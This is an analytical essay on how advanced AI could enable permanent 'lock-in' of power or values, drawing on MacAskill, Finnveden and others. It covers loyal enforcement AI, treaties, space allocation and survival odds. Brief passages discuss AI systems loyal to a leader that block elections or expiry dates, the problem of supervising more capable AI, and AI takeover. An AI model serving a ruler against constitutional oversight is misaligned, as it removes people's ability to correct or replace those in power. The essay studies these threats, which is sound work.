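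That much surveillance may not be necessary. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the institution would need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten all of its copies at once, and from escaping into space to found a rival civilisation. It might also have to suppress a few ideas or technologies, if some arguments could corrupt its AI systems or if its AI was stable but inferior. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security. A hack that would cause limited damage in a world of many governments could be disastrous if the world depended on one.

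The institution's AI systems would also have trouble supervising any AI much more capable than themselves, because they might not understand what it was doing. The institution would therefore have to own the best AI in the world or ban any AI better than its own.

An institution can make revolution impossible and still let people vote its leaders out, as long as its AI systems follow the constitution and would enforce the election result. If the systems obey the leader instead, neither a vote nor a revolution can remove him.

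### Several powers that cannot conquer each other

Lock-in may not require a single ruler. Under defence dominance, holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, so even a fairly weak country can keep what it has. MacAskill argues that if this remained true up to and including technological maturity, several powers could coexist indefinitely. Each could use AI to enforce its own constitution at home.

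Every past period in which defence had the advantage was temporary. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break down their walls, and trenches favoured them until armies learned to use tanks. A power that relied on defence would need it to keep the advantage through every new weapon on the way to technological maturity. One dominant institution could avoid this problem by controlling which weapons anyone invented.

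On the other hand, defence dominance makes it more likely that some powerful actor's preferences will last, because several powers would all have to lose their founders' values. If four powers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of eventually losing them, there is a 41 per cent chance that all four sets of values survive and a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one does. A single world government with the same 20 per cent risk has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its values. With several powers, however, each one's preferences will shape only part of the future.

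Rivals could also bind themselves by treaty. In MacAskill's version, two countries agree that every military and police AI in both will be loyal to the treaty and refuse any order to break it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which groups with different values design AI systems to pursue a compromise between them and arm those systems to enforce it. Such a treaty would hold even if one country later grew much stronger, because that country's own military AIs would still be loyal to the treaty.

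Checking the actual goals of the other side's AI systems would be difficult, as Assadi warned. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had no secret army of robots outside the agreement. This may be the harder problem, because inspectors can examine only the machines they know about.

Both sides might want a treaty of this kind just to avoid a war. The treaty could be temporary, but if each government feared what the other would do when it expired, both would have a reason to make it permanent.

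### Dividing up the stars

Defenders may be most likely to have the advantage in space, where attackers have to travel for years and can be seen coming. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first can keep them for as long as they like, so how people divide them matters a great deal.

The division could happen soon after AI starts to transform the economy. MacAskill estimates that the Sun probably produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build factories on arrival and then radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

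He considers several ways of allocating the stars:

- If each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins will control nearly everything from then on.
- If governments auction the stars, the people who are richest on the day of the auction will get most of them. A thousand people who owned half of the world's wealth could buy about half of the galaxy.
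- People could agree on a principle of fairness, but they might choose a bad one. An equal division of the Milky Way among everyone now alive would give each person at least 12 stars and leave none for anyone born later.

Owners could trade or give away their stars afterwards, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. This would be true even if no owner intended it, as long as owners lived indefinitely or left their property to heirs. But if star systems were easy to capture, ownership would not be secure and selection among rivals would continue.

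Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recommends a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, so that nobody makes an irreversible choice in a hurry. The ban would have to bind everyone able to launch, and there may soon be very few of them. In a Forethought podcast from November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space. Those rivals might respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break it but refrain from using that capability.

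An early lead in orbit does not guarantee a lead in interstellar space, but the podcast also describes ways a lead could grow. The first country to build industry in space gets the best orbits, has more chances to learn from its mistakes, and can use materials found there instead of launching them from Earth.

### Disasters and other civilisations

An asteroid impact or other natural disaster could still end a regime that had no human enemies. Toby Ord estimated that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If that risk stayed constant for a million years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 63 per cent.

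Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to survive nearly all of these disasters. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people everywhere mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that plants need. An institution run by machines could rely on nuclear power or several years' worth of stored energy. Diseases do not infect computers, and computer viruses would be unlikely to evolve, because error correction would prevent the copying mistakes that evolution requires. A large enough object could melt the Earth's surface by hitting it, but nothing bigger than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs has struck in the past 100 million years. Settling a few nearby solar systems would protect the institution even if the Earth were lost, and messages between them would take several years.

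Aliens are a greater threat because they might be at least as powerful as the institution. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity's descendants first see another civilisation billions of years from now. If territory in space was easy to defend, each civilisation could then keep its own values in its own region.

The danger from outsiders would eventually end. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have made all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies impossible to reach. If a single institution controlled all the galaxies within its reach by then, it would never meet an outsider again.

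MacAskill thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died. If only humans died, he thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. So even extinction may mostly affect whose preferences shape this region, rather than whether any do.

### How a short reign could become a permanent one

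A group might keep power for a very long time by extending its rule in stages, without planning every stage at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of ruling for ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will rule for another 20, then use the 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to avoid falling back.

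Twenty periods that start at ten years and double each time add up to about 10.5 million years. How many regimes last that long depends on the risk of losing power in each period. The table compares three cases, all with a risk of about 10 per cent in the first decade:

| Risk of losing power | Still ruling after 310 years (5 periods) | After about 10,000 years (10 periods) | After about 10 million years (20 periods) | For ever |
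|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 4% | almost none | almost none | none |
| 10% every period | 59% | 35% | 12% | none |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second case, the yearly risk falls as the regime ages, because the same 10 per cent risk is spread over twice as many years each time. But each doubling of age still removes another tenth of the surviving regimes, so a falling yearly risk is not enough for a regime to last for ever. To have any chance of that, the risk per period has to fall so fast that the risks over all periods add up to a finite total. Halving the risk each period achieves this, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never exceeds 20 per cent.

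"For ever" may be an unnecessarily strict standard. Only about 37 doublings separate ten years from a trillion, so a regime with a constant 1 per cent risk of losing power during each doubling would have about a 69 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. This still requires the regime to be 99 per cent likely to survive its first decade, and its yearly risk to halve with each doubling after that.

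There are reasons to expect the risk to fall. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime can learn from experience how to build more stable AI, and that many of the necessary steps have to be taken only once. For example, a government that has set up a way to check all important AI systems can keep using it with little extra effort. The regime can also put off deciding exactly what to preserve. It might secure only its own position at first, and start making particular laws permanent a century later.

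But the first decade could be unusually dangerous. AI may speed up invention, and with it the shifts in power that lead to wars, so that ten years bring as much upheaval as a century does now. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a reason to invest early in stability. Even rulers who only wanted to live out their natural lifespans might have to build institutions that could last many generations at today's pace of change.

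We can't tell from history whether regimes make themselves more secure in this way. Old regimes may look safer than young ones only because the weak ones have already fallen. If 90 per cent of new regimes have a 50 per cent risk of falling in each period and the rest have a 1 per cent risk, the average risk is 45 per cent at first. Among those that survive five periods, it is only 12 per cent, although no regime has become safer.

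The scheme also fails if there is a danger that no ruler can reduce. A one in a million chance each year of a disaster beyond the regime's control would hardly matter for the first few thousand years. But the seventeenth period would last about 655,000 years, with a 48 per cent chance of such a disaster, and only about one regime in 36,000 would complete all 20 periods.

A group can also keep power while its values change. In the earlier example of an institution that kept improving its AI, the chance of avoiding value drift was 82 per cent. If the chance of keeping power is 81 per cent and the two risks are independent, the group would keep both its power and its founders' values about 66 per cent of the time.

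MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He thinks it may already be possible to start the process. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal principles into AI-run institutions, the founders who wrote its constitution will have achieved lock-in without knowing that computers would exist.

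### Does every open society close in the end?

Even if most attempts at lock-in fail, there could be very many of them. A society with some chance each year of entering a stable state is almost certain to enter one eventually, unless that chance falls towards zero (see the first section).

If a society's chance of closing started at one in a thousand per year and halved every century, it would have only about an 18 per cent chance of ever closing. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if closure ever became permanently unlikely, something about society must already have become stable. That is true, but the stable feature might be only a widespread habit of resisting dictators, which would not mean that any one ruler's preferences had won.

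The argument also assumes that stable states are permanent. If each one lasted 100,000 years on average and the open periods between them lasted a thousand, society would spend about 99 per cent of its time in a stable state, but a different group might be in charge each time. The first group to achieve stability would then hold great power for an extremely long time without determining what came after. The argument also gives no reason to think that the people who hold power when AGI arrives will be the ones who bring about a stable state. If the chance of anyone doing so is one in a thousand per year, somebody will probably do it eventually, but the chance that it happens in the next 50 years is only about 5 per cent.

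MacAskill needs further reasons to expect lock-in soon, and one he gives is that rulers have usually tried to entrench themselves when they could. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Stalin's purges of 1936 to 1938 killed about a million people. These cases show that the motive to entrench oneself is common, but both men were trying to eliminate current enemies, and neither had to decide whether to bind himself permanently.

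### What the probability estimates measure

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If we now thought the future was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, then after a fall of a third, a well-informed observer in 2100 would give one of these outcomes a probability of about 79 per cent. The average fall would also be a third if there were a one in three chance that something this century settled which outcome we get, and otherwise nothing changed.

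This estimate concerns the reduction in variance in how good the future will be, not the chance that one group will rule for ever. It includes extinction and takeover by AI, but he attributes most of the reduction to other causes, including treaties and the division of space among many owners, which need not produce a single winner. If two rival dictators would create different but equally bad worlds, the variance would not fall when one defeated the other.

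Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that people could build a society that would stay stable for a trillion years, and they think the arguments support a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth. These estimates of feasibility assume that AGI exists and that somebody powerful enough wants stability and is willing to commit the necessary resources. How likely those conditions are depends on politics and on what people want, which they discuss only briefly.

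Barnett calls a strong form of lock-in soon after human labour becomes obsolete "plausible but unlikely", though he thinks some weaker forms are likely. In the discussion of Dung's paper, he argues that civilisation has never had much central control over its values and sees no reason why AI would change this. Even if people aligned AI perfectly, culture and evolution could still change their values greatly. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this time the groups in power could be immortal and digital minds would be possible. Barnett doubts that any group would keep both roughly the same form and the same level of power. He described his answers as quick and loose, and he mainly generalises from a past in which nobody had the technology in question, but the people who expect lock-in have no examples of it at all.

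### The danger of preventing lock-in

Measures against lock-in might also cause it. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend perhaps many centuries debating what to value before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He recognised the paradox that the world would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values.

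Hanson thinks MacAskill greatly underestimates the danger, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations for centuries would also be strong enough to impose its own values on them. He accepts that unrestrained competition may eventually make values converge, but he expects this to happen much faster under a central power. He suspects that many people favour such a power because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose a fair contest.

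*Beyond Existential Risk* contains an example that supports his caution. In the example, terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove that risk, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable from then on. If a future with neither extinction nor a world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk greater than 5 per cent. Someone who expected a world government to become a permanent tyranny would demand a far greater reduction in risk.

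One compromise is to limit how long any central power can last. The Forethought note on world government recommends that a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement, with a date by which the members must negotiate a new one. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under this kind of agreement. The note also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes in advance, because a country that could create millions of digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest.

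However, a ten-year agreement also gives its leaders ten years with the most powerful technology in the world, which is all that MacAskill's imaginary rulers had at the start. The expiry date will not remove them if the AI systems that would have to enforce it are loyal to them. An expiry date is more likely to work if those systems obey several governments jointly, because any one government could then refuse to let the others stay in power.
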